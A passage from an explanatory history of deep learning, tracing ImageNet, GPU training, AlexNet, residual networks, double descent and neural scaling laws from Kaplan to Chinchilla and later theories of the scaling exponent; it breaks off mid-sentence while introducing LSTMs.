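In computer vision, the large dataset came before a method that could make good use of it. Fei-Fei Li had built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories and found that algorithms did better with larger and more varied training sets. After she became a professor at Princeton in January 2007, she wanted to cover nearly every kind of object. According to Understanding AI, she started from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, removed verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, and kept about 22,000 nouns for things that people can count.

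Her team found candidate pictures with image search engines and needed people to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would take more than 18 years to do this. They instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Paying three people to check each of the 14 million images in the final collection nearly used up the laboratory's money.

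Li's colleagues doubted that existing algorithms would benefit from so many images. A mentor told her in 2007, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." When she published ImageNet in 2009, the main computer vision conference put it in a poster session, where it drew little attention.

To attract interest, Li started an annual contest on a smaller set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Eleven teams entered in 2010. A support vector machine won, but Li judged it only slightly better than existing work. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and the winner, another support vector machine, barely improved on the first. Its top five guesses included the right category for about 75 per cent of the images. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

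Those two results show that a dataset about 150 times larger than Li's earlier one was not enough to bring a sudden advance with the methods then in use. They don't measure how much the extra images helped, because both winners could train on the full contest set. In 2012 a deep neural network reached 85 per cent in the same contest.

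## Deep networks, 2006 to 2015: how training was made to benefit from size

The network that won the 2012 contest had much the same design as the ones LeCun built in the 1990s. According to Understanding AI, the main difference was size. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while the 2012 winner had eight layers and 60 million. In 1998 nobody had enough labelled images or a fast enough computer for a network that large, and deep networks often failed to train at all. Researchers removed these obstacles between 2006 and 2015.

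### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train a deep network without sending an error signal through all of its layers. The method builds the network from the bottom up. Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, the kind of network that the Netflix winners blended with matrix factorisation. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes the procedure for images as follows.

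1. Show the layer a training image x. Hidden unit j switches on with probability σ(bⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢ), the sigmoid of its weighted inputs.
2. Run the same weights in reverse to produce an imitation of the image from the hidden units, then compute the hidden units again from the imitation.
3. Change each weight wᵢⱼ in proportion to xᵢhⱼ for the real image minus xᵢhⱼ for the imitation, where hⱼ is 1 if hidden unit j is on and 0 if it is off.
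4. Once the layer has learned to imitate the images well, treat the states of its hidden units as the training images for the next layer.

Afterwards the program adds an output layer and adjusts the whole network by backpropagation on labelled examples. By then the lower layers already detect useful features, so the weak gradient reaching them matters less. Pretraining therefore dealt with the way training failed in larger networks. It also eased the shortage of data, because the four pretraining steps need no labels.

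This left computing time as the obstacle. The recent networks of this type that Raina and colleagues listed each had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. They wanted to train one with 100 million, which would have taken several weeks on an ordinary processor. So they used graphics processors (GPUs), chips that draw video-game scenes by doing many simple calculations at once. CUDA, software that Nvidia had announced in 2006, let programmers use its GPUs for other work. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can compute many entries of the result at the same time.

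Getting data to the GPU was slow, however. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, of which only 0.5 per cent was arithmetic and the rest was copying. The team therefore kept all the parameters on the GPU and sent it images in large batches. The GPU was 13 times faster than a dual-core processor on the smallest network they timed and 73 times faster on the largest, which had 45 million parameters. On that network, a million examples took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. Large networks gained more because they kept more of the GPU busy.

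Raina and colleagues measured only speed. They expected larger networks to be more accurate, partly because of Banko and Brill's results with a billion words, but did not test this.

In the same year Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech, and he was surprised by how good the results were. He told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards and then, according to Understanding AI, asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused. Speech recognition was an early success for deep networks, but it is weaker evidence that depth helps than recognising photographs is, because kernel methods later matched fully connected networks on speech.

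### Better starting weights, and a very large plain network

Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed a much cheaper remedy in 2010. When an error signal passes back through a layer, it changes by a factor of roughly

√n × typical weight × slope

where n is the number of units sending signals back. Glorot and Bengio drew the starting weights at random with a variance of 2/(inputs + outputs), counting the units on either side of the layer. With 100 units on each side, a typical weight is 0.1, and √100 × 0.1 is 1. If the units use tanh, whose slope near zero is also about 1, the signal comes out about as large as it went in. With weights drawn between −0.1 and 0.1, as in the earlier example, it would shrink to 0.58 of its size in each layer and to about 0.4 per cent after ten. The new rule made deeper networks trainable at no extra cost in compute, though it controls the signal only at the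 start of training.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether plain networks needed pretraining or just more training time. They trained fully connected networks, without convolution or pretraining, by ordinary backpropagation on the MNIST digits. Before each pass through the data, their program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 digits afresh, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice. A GPU made training 40 times faster.

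| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

In the first four rows, error falls each time size and training time go up. Each drop is only three to six digits out of 10,000, so the steady trend is more convincing than any single comparison. The best earlier results, 0.39 and 0.40 per cent, came from more complicated methods. The support vector machine trained on 8.1 million distorted digits had reached 0.67 per cent.

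The fresh distortions supplied enough data to keep a network with 12 million weights from overfitting. The GPU made the experiment practical, since without it the best run would have been 40 times slower and taken over six months. The starting weights may also have helped. Cireşan and colleagues drew them between −0.05 and 0.05, and by the formula above, an error signal passes back through a layer of 1,000 units with such weights almost unchanged.

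These remedies did not yet make deeper networks reliably better. The network with nine hidden layers trained for nearly as long as the best network but did worse than the one with four hidden layers. It also had fewer weights than the best network, so the table doesn't show the effect of depth separately from the effect of size.

### AlexNet

The 2012 winner is known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Hinton at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network of 650,000 units, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, trained without pretraining.

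They considered the shape of the unit the most important of the network's unusual features. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which Vinod Nair and Hinton had introduced in 2010, computes

f(s) = max(0, s)

The ReLU's slope is 1 for any positive s, however large. The slopes of ten sigmoids in a row shrink an error signal to about a millionth of its size at best, while ten active ReLUs leave it unchanged. When s is negative, the slope is zero and the unit learns nothing from that example. The team therefore started many of the offsets at 1, so that most units would be active early in training. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25 per cent six times faster than the same network with tanh units. The ReLU thus reduced optimisation error and saved compute.

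The network had 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, so the next problem was overfitting. The team used two remedies. One was to cut random patches from each image and mirror half of them, which multiplied the number of training images by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. The main processor prepared the patches while the GPUs worked on the previous batch, so they took no extra time. Without them, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

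The other remedy was dropout, a recent invention of Hinton's group. For each training example, the program switches off each hidden unit in certain layers with probability ½. A unit can't rely on any particular other unit being present, so it has to learn something that is useful in many combinations. At test time all the units are on, and the program halves their outputs to compensate. The result approximates the average of a vast number of networks that share their weights, so dropout lowers variance much as a random forest does, without training the networks separately. Training took about twice as many steps with dropout, but the extra compute lowered estimation error, which more passes through the same images without dropout could not have done.

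Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning estimates, in *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, that training used about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP and would have taken well over a month on an ordinary processor. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the units on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

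The contest counted an answer as wrong if the right category was not among a program's five best guesses.

| Entry | Top-five error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up, an average of several classifiers | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| One larger AlexNet, first trained on all 15 million ImageNet images | 16.6% |
| Average of five AlexNets | 16.4% |
| Winning entry, an average of seven networks | 15.3% |

The winning error rate of 15.3 per cent depended partly on an ensemble, but a single network accounted for 8 of the 10.9 percentage points between the winner and the runner-up.

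The team also found that removing any one of the middle layers raised the error of the network's first guess by about 2 percentage points, although by the team's count each convolutional layer held no more than about 1 per cent of the parameters. The amount of arithmetic these layers do helps explain this. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the five convolutional layers together have under 4 per cent of the parameters but do about 90 per cent of the arithmetic, because each shared weight is used at many places in the image. Most of AlexNet's compute therefore went into layers that added few parameters to estimate from the data.

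In another test, a network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, small enough to train on one card, had a top-five error 1.2 points higher. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested they could improve the results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Their tests of layers and filters support this, but only over a small range of sizes. AlexNet's lead over the runner-up is weaker evidence about the effect of compute, because the two systems differed in almost every respect.

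### Sixteen thousand cores and twelve graphics cards

Le, Ranzato and colleagues had already trained a much bigger network on a much bigger computer. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), they used 1,000 machines at Google, with 16,000 processor cores in total, for three days. Their network had a billion parameters and learned to reconstruct 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its units came to respond to faces. They could use that unit's output alone to tell faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "not a face". Other units responded to human bodies and to cats.

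They then trained the network further to recognise ImageNet categories. On a version of the dataset with about 10,000 categories, it was right 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for the same network starting from random weights. Pretraining helped, but the network could reach most of that accuracy without it.

The Toronto team tested AlexNet, with one extra convolutional layer, on the same version of ImageNet, and its first guess was right 32.6 per cent of the time. The two groups split the images differently, but that hardly matters for a gap this large. AlexNet had about a sixteenth as many parameters as Le and colleagues' network, and the team normally trained it on two graphics cards, which cost a tiny fraction of what a thousand machines did. Le and colleagues gave every location in the image its own weights and spent much of their training on reconstructing video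 frames, while AlexNet shared weights across locations and was trained only to classify images.

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, later trained a network similar in design to Google's, with 1.8 billion parameters, in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Its best face-detecting unit was 88 per cent accurate. The twelve GPUs could together do about 12 trillion operations a second. Google's 16,000 cores could in theory do about 800 trillion, at the speed that *Dive into Deep Learning* gives for processors of the time. This comparison of maximum speeds is rough, but it suggests that most of the larger cluster's capacity was not used for useful arithmetic.

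Communication is the most likely explanation. If several machines each train a copy of a network with 250 million parameters on different images, they must keep exchanging their corrections, which fill a gigabyte. Coates and colleagues point out that a GPU can compute the corrections from one image in milliseconds, but sending them over an ordinary network connection takes at least eight seconds. So they bought much faster connections and gave each GPU its own region of the image, so that it needed data from other GPUs mainly at the edges of its region.

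They also had to use each chip better. Their first program reached only 300 billion operations a second on each GPU. They then changed the network slightly so that large blocks of units read the same patch of the image. This turned the work into ordinary multiplication of dense tables, and the main calculations ran at 700 to 890 billion operations a second on the same GPU.

The team could train an 11-billion-parameter network on 16 machines in about three days, but it performed worse than the smaller one.

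| Best unit for recognising | 1.8 billion parameters | 11 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 73.0% | 69.4% |

This surprised the team, who thought such large networks might need new algorithms. In another test, training all the layers of the smaller network together lowered the training loss but did not make the units better at recognising objects. Faster communication had made the compute usable, but training a network to reconstruct images more closely was a poor way to teach it to recognise objects.

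### Why a deeper network did worse

After AlexNet, networks for labelled images kept getting deeper, and by 2015 the best had between 16 and 30 layers. That year Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which made deep networks easier to train. It works on a batch of examples at a time. For each unit, the program subtracts the batch's mean from the weighted sum s and divides by the batch's standard deviation:

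new s = g · (s − mean) / (standard deviation) + h

Training sets g and h, so it can still give the unit whatever range works well. Good starting weights give signals a reasonable size when training begins, and batch normalisation keeps their size reasonable as the weights change. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) credited these two methods with largely solving the problem of vanishing gradients, so that networks with tens of layers at least began to learn.

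But adding more layers could still make a network worse. A team at Microsoft Research trained plain networks with 20 and 56 layers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network used about three times as much compute per image but had a higher error on both the training and test images.

The deeper network did worse even on its training images, so the cause was not overfitting from a shortage of data. It could also represent everything the shallower network could, since it could copy the 20 trained layers and have the other 36 pass their input on unchanged. The remaining explanation is optimisation error, meaning that training failed to find a good setting of the weights even though one existed.

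On ImageNet, a plain network with 34 layers had a higher training error than one with 18, even when the team trained for three times as many steps. They also checked that the gradients had a healthy size, so vanishing gradients were probably not the cause. They guessed that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, but left finding the cause to later work.

Their remedy was to add the input of every two or three layers to the output of those layers:

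y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is what the layers compute. The layers now have to learn only the difference between the input and the desired output. If the desired output is x itself, training can push their weights towards zero. Without the shortcut, the same layers would need precise weights to reproduce x after passing it through several nonlinear units. The shortcut also lets error signals travel back through the addition, bypassing the layers' weights. Networks built like this are called residual networks, or ResNets.

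The next table shows how often the first guess was wrong on ImageNet.

| Layers | Multiplications and additions per image | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| 50 | 3.8 billion | not reported | 22.85% |
| 101 | 7.6 billion | not reported | 21.75% |
| 152 | 11.3 billion | not reported | 21.43% |

The first two rows are the clearest test of what makes extra compute useful. In each row, the plain and residual networks have the same number of layers and parameters, the same training images and procedure, and almost the same amount of arithmetic, since the shortcuts only add numbers that have already been computed. At 18 layers the two are equally accurate, so the shortcuts do not improve accuracy at every size. Going from 18 to 34 layers doubles the compute per image, which raised the plain network's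 error by 0.6 points and lowered the residual network's by almost 2.9. AlexNet's success came from several changes at once, and Cireşan and colleagues increased size and training time together, so neither result isolates the effect of a single change.

A rise of 0.6 points in one pair of runs is weak evidence by itself, but the training errors and the experiments on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison with simplified networks, training ten of each type. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.5 times higher in plain networks and 1.5 times higher in residual ones, so the shortcuts reduced the problem in this setting but did not remove it. The deepest plain network had to train in smaller steps than the others, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

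An average of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-five error of 3.57 per cent. The 152-layer network was more accurate than VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014, and needed less arithmetic per image than VGG-19's 19.6 billion operations. But the gains from depth were already getting smaller. Going from 101 to 152 layers took about 50 per cent more compute and lowered the error by only 0.3 points.

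Kaiming He and colleagues also trained very deep residual networks on CIFAR-10. Test error fell from 8.75 per cent with 20 layers to 6.43 per cent with 110. A network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty and got fewer than one in a thousand training images wrong, but its test error was 7.93 per cent. The team attributed this to overfitting, as the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. Using roughly ten times the compute of the 110-layer network had again brought no improvement, this time because there was too little data.

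## Scaling laws, 2017 to 2022: improvement becomes predictable

The 1,202-layer network was larger but was not trained on more images. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured what happens when a network and its training set grow together. They took leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and trained them on portions of the data that roughly doubled in size each time. For each portion, they searched for the network size that made the fewest errors on held-out examples. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

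In all four areas, error fell as a power law, n^(−β), where n is the number of examples. The last column follows from β.

| Task | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.31 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.13 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.09 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.07 | 36,000 times |

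Statistical theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but in practice error fell much more slowly. Changing the network design or optimiser raised or lowered the error but hardly changed the slope.

The power law covers only the middle of the learning curve. With fewer than about 25 images per ImageNet category, the networks did no better than guessing. With enough data, the error should reach a floor, called the irreducible error, but the team reached it only on toy problems. In between, a network of fixed size stops improving once it runs out of capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

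The curves also helped the team find out why a run had gone wrong. When their word models did worse than the trend on larger portions of text, they changed the batch size and the step size, which closed much of the gap. The cause was therefore optimisation error, which they could detect because they knew from the curves what the loss should have been.

The best network size grew more slowly than the number of training examples, n. For word models it rose as n^0.69, so the compute for one pass through the data, which is proportional to network size times n, rose as n^1.69. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 50 million times as much compute. For image models, whose best size rose as n^0.57, it takes about 34 times as much.

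Searching for the best size at every step is expensive. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, avoided the search by fitting one formula to both quantities:

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

Here m is the number of parameters. The terms roughly match Bottou and Bousquet's estimation error, approximation error and irreducible loss. If the first term is much larger than the second, a bigger network barely helps, which explains the plateaus. The team tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. On ImageNet they fitted it to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count, trained on at most an eighth of the images, and then predicted the error for all the larger combinations of network and dataset size. The predictions were off by 4.5 per cent on average, and by 0.5 per cent on a collection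 of Wikipedia text.

### Double descent

Under this formula a larger network never does worse, but the team noted that error eventually rose. Geman and colleagues would have expected this rise, since they thought variance grows with network size. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal showed that the U-shaped curve is only the first part of a longer one. They trained models on 10,000 MNIST digits using Rahimi and Recht's random features. As they added features, test error followed a pattern they called double descent. It fell, rose to a sharp peak at around 10,000 features, and then fell again to below its earlier minimum.

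The peak comes where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. At that point only one setting of the parameters fits them all, including their noise, and it often has very large values that cancel out on the training examples but not on new ones. With more parameters, many settings fit perfectly, and common training methods tend to find one with small values, which usually gives smoother predictions.

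In a simple case the effect follows from an exact formula. Suppose a linear model with p independent, normally distributed inputs learns from n examples whose noise has variance 1, and training picks the smallest weights that fit best. The expected error caused by the noise is p/(n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1. With 100 examples, this gives:

| Parameters | Error caused by noise |
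|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The table leaves out bias. Whether the largest model predicts best overall depends on whether small weights suit the problem.

Later in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in residual networks and transformers, most clearly when some training labels were wrong. Error could also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. For some network sizes, extra examples made predictions worse because they moved the peak in error to those sizes. Stopping training at the best moment often removed the peak.

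This may explain why variance unexpectedly dipped in the largest networks in Geman's digit experiment. Each network had to match 2,000 numbers, ten outputs for each of 200 images. The largest had about 6,400 weights, so it was probably past the peak.

Double descent therefore showed that a model with more parameters than examples does not have to predict badly, so the number of parameters alone was no longer a reason to keep a model small. The older view had theoretical support, but *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the mathematical bounds on error were persistently loose, and that some rose with model size when real error fell. Larger models can still overfit, as the 1,202-layer network probably did.

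### OpenAI's advice: mostly bigger models

Language models can largely avoid the peak because there is so much text that they rarely need to train on any of it twice. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) found no peak in transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, trained at OpenAI on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models also reached a given loss with fewer examples than smaller ones, the opposite of what the old argument implied.

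The loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With N parameters and D tokens, the team fitted:

- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 when only model size is limited
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 when only data is limited
- L proportional to C^(−0.050) when compute is limited and well divided

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. The trends with compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and the network's proportions, such as depth relative to width, made little difference.

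The fits also implied how to divide compute between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," the team wrote. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

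Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formulas would eventually contradict each other. With data growing so slowly, the compute formula at some point predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and said their laws must break down by then. GPT-3 used about a third of that amount.

### DeepMind's correction

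Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways: by taking the lowest loss that any run reached at each amount of compute, by comparing model sizes at nine fixed budgets, and by fitting a formula of the same form as Rosenfeld's:

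L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

All three methods indicated that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. For a millionfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 24,000 times as large and the amount of training text 42 times as large, while Hoffmann's makes both about 1,000 times as large.

To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also used a better optimiser, so the new division of compute between parameters and text may not account for all of the improvement. These were also the only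 two comparable runs at that scale.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found that step sizes explained little of the disagreement, though Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed them for it. Training usually ends with smaller and smaller steps, but Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so shorter runs ended while the steps were still large. Porian's team reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the set-up one change at a time, in over 900 training runs. Kaplan's exponent had been 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

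| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Like Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the decay in step size to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch and step size for each model, without the decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models but about 90 per cent for the smallest. The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the steps are still growing. Kaplan's lasted 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models had to be trained on more text than they needed to get past it. The best amount of text therefore seemed to grow very slowly as models became large enough for this not to matter.

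Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to a related omission. Kaplan's parameter counts left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, which makes up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song generated artificial results from Hoffmann's formula, using Kaplan's model sizes and counting method, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations differ in detail, but both involve errors that were large in small models and shrank in bigger ones. Such errors can mislead forecasters because they change the slope of the trend while leaving the points close to a straight line.

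Hoffmann's paper contained a mistake too. Its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 240 runs from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's graphs and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

This version implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early.

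### Dividing 10^23 operations

Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the total compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and C = 120N². With 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the compute used for GPT-3, N is therefore √(10^23/120), or about 29 billion parameters, and D is about 580 billion tokens. The table uses the corrected formula to compare this with other ways of using the same compute.

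| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 10 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 29 billion | 580 billion | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 90 billion | 190 billion | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 290 billion | 57 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

A model three times larger or smaller than optimal does about as well as an optimal model trained with two thirds of the compute. If its size is off by a factor of ten, it does as well as an optimal model trained with less than a fifth of the compute. By the same formula, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the switch from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's as a multiplier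 on compute that depends on the size of the run.

*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that 20 training tokens per parameter was also nearly optimal on the Pile, a public collection of text that DeepMind had not used for training. But this ratio minimises only the compute used in training. A smaller model trained on more tokens can take less compute overall, because it needs less each time someone uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters as having 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

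### Forecasting GPT-4

A developer can usually afford only one run at the largest size, so it has to choose the settings using smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a power law with a constant term to their losses, as Henighan and colleagues had done. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

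It also forecast one practical skill, writing short programs that pass a set of tests, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

Other abilities "remain hard to predict", the company wrote. One test, called Hindsight Neglect, checks whether a model can judge a bet by its odds even when the outcome suggests a different judgment. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well, so extending the trend would have given the wrong answer. The report also includes no advance forecast for the exams that drew the most attention, such as a simulated bar exam. GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on that exam, and GPT-3.5 in about the bottom tenth.

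Loss can fall smoothly while test scores change unevenly, because the two measure different things. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains this for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.12, and a larger model gives them 0.15 and 0.20. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but still picks the wrong one. To forecast the score, you would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers on each question.

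### Why a power law?

None of these fits explains why loss follows a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that knowing what sets the exponent might show how far researchers can raise it. This would be useful because a method that raises the exponent saves a larger fraction of compute as runs grow, while one that only lowers the coefficient saves the same fraction at every scale.

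One family of theories, from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan among others, explains scaling laws by the geometry of the data. Real images or sentences fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, like a curved surface with d dimensions. If a model with N parameters divides this surface into about N patches and fits a linear function on each, the width of a patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). The squared error of a linear fit is proportional to the fourth power of the width, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). With 12 dimensions the exponent is about 0.33, and with 50 it is 0.08. On this account, only data with fewer effective dimensions would raise the exponent.

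A second family extends the work of Bordelon and colleagues on the order in which a kernel learns patterns. If the patterns' strengths fall off as a power law, so does the loss. In a deep network, the order changes during training. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) stresses that scaling depends on the order after training, because the order at the start can't predict how networks that learn features will scale. A method that learned better features could therefore have a steeper scaling curve.

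The third family includes the model by Zou and colleagues, in which a network learns common patterns, or skills, before rare ones. In such models, changing the mix of training data could change the exponent, but enlarging the network could not. These models also fit the mixed record of forecasting, since a single skill can appear quite suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly.

For years these theories could explain an exponent after the fact but not calculate it for real text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for the case where data is the limit. It used measurements of how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to guess as the context gets longer. Roughly, links between distant tokens are so weak that noise hides them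 in a small sample. With more text, the model can learn longer links and use more context, so the loss falls. With no adjustable numbers, the theory matched the measured curves of two kinds of transformer on children's stories and on Wikipedia text. This is the strongest evidence so far that the data determines the exponent, though it comes only from small experiments.

A rival idea from the same year is that the exponent hardly depends on the data. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) studies softmax, the step in which a transformer turns scores into probabilities. An option becomes nearly certain only if its score keeps growing, and training raises that score more and more slowly. In toy models, the loss then falls with an exponent of one third, even when the data has no power law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalises this into the hypothesis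 that changes to the architecture or the data affect only the coefficients.

The corrected DeepMind exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are close to a third, as are Hestness's for images and speech. His exponents for language are far lower, but he fitted them without a floor, which makes a curve look flatter than it is. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites evidence against the hypothesis, from work in which the exponent changed with how the data was processed and whether the network learned features. It also warns that the power law itself may partly result from fitting too restricted a formula. If the exponent is fixed, better methods can reduce the compute needed for a given result by a constant factor but can't make the curve steeper.

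### A poor bargain?

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that a power law means diminishing returns. With their exponent, halving the loss takes a million times the compute. Pearce and Song calculate that under the later formula, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178), so halving that part takes about 50 times the compute. For the 29-billion-parameter model, that part is only 0.21 out of a total loss of 2.03. Fifty times the compute would lower the total by about 5 per cent, and no amount could halve it, because the floor is 1.82.

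A small change in loss can matter a great deal, as it did with Henighan's image classifiers. According to the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 1.3 per cent lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer mistakes on MMLU. Part of that improvement may come from other differences between the two models. Developers could use the scaling laws to predict quite precisely how much compute they would need to reach a given loss, but they had to train the model to find out what it could do.

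## From recurrent networks to transformers: did the architecture change the returns?

Hestness's curves for text came from recurrent networks, while OpenAI and DeepMind measured theirs on transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. If the transformer made the loss curve steeper and not just lower, part of the value of today's large budgets comes from the design.

### One token at a time

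Before 2017 the usual network for text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997 as an answer to the vanishing gradient. Besides its output h, it keeps a list of numbers c, called the cell. In the standard version, it updates both at every token t:

c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g

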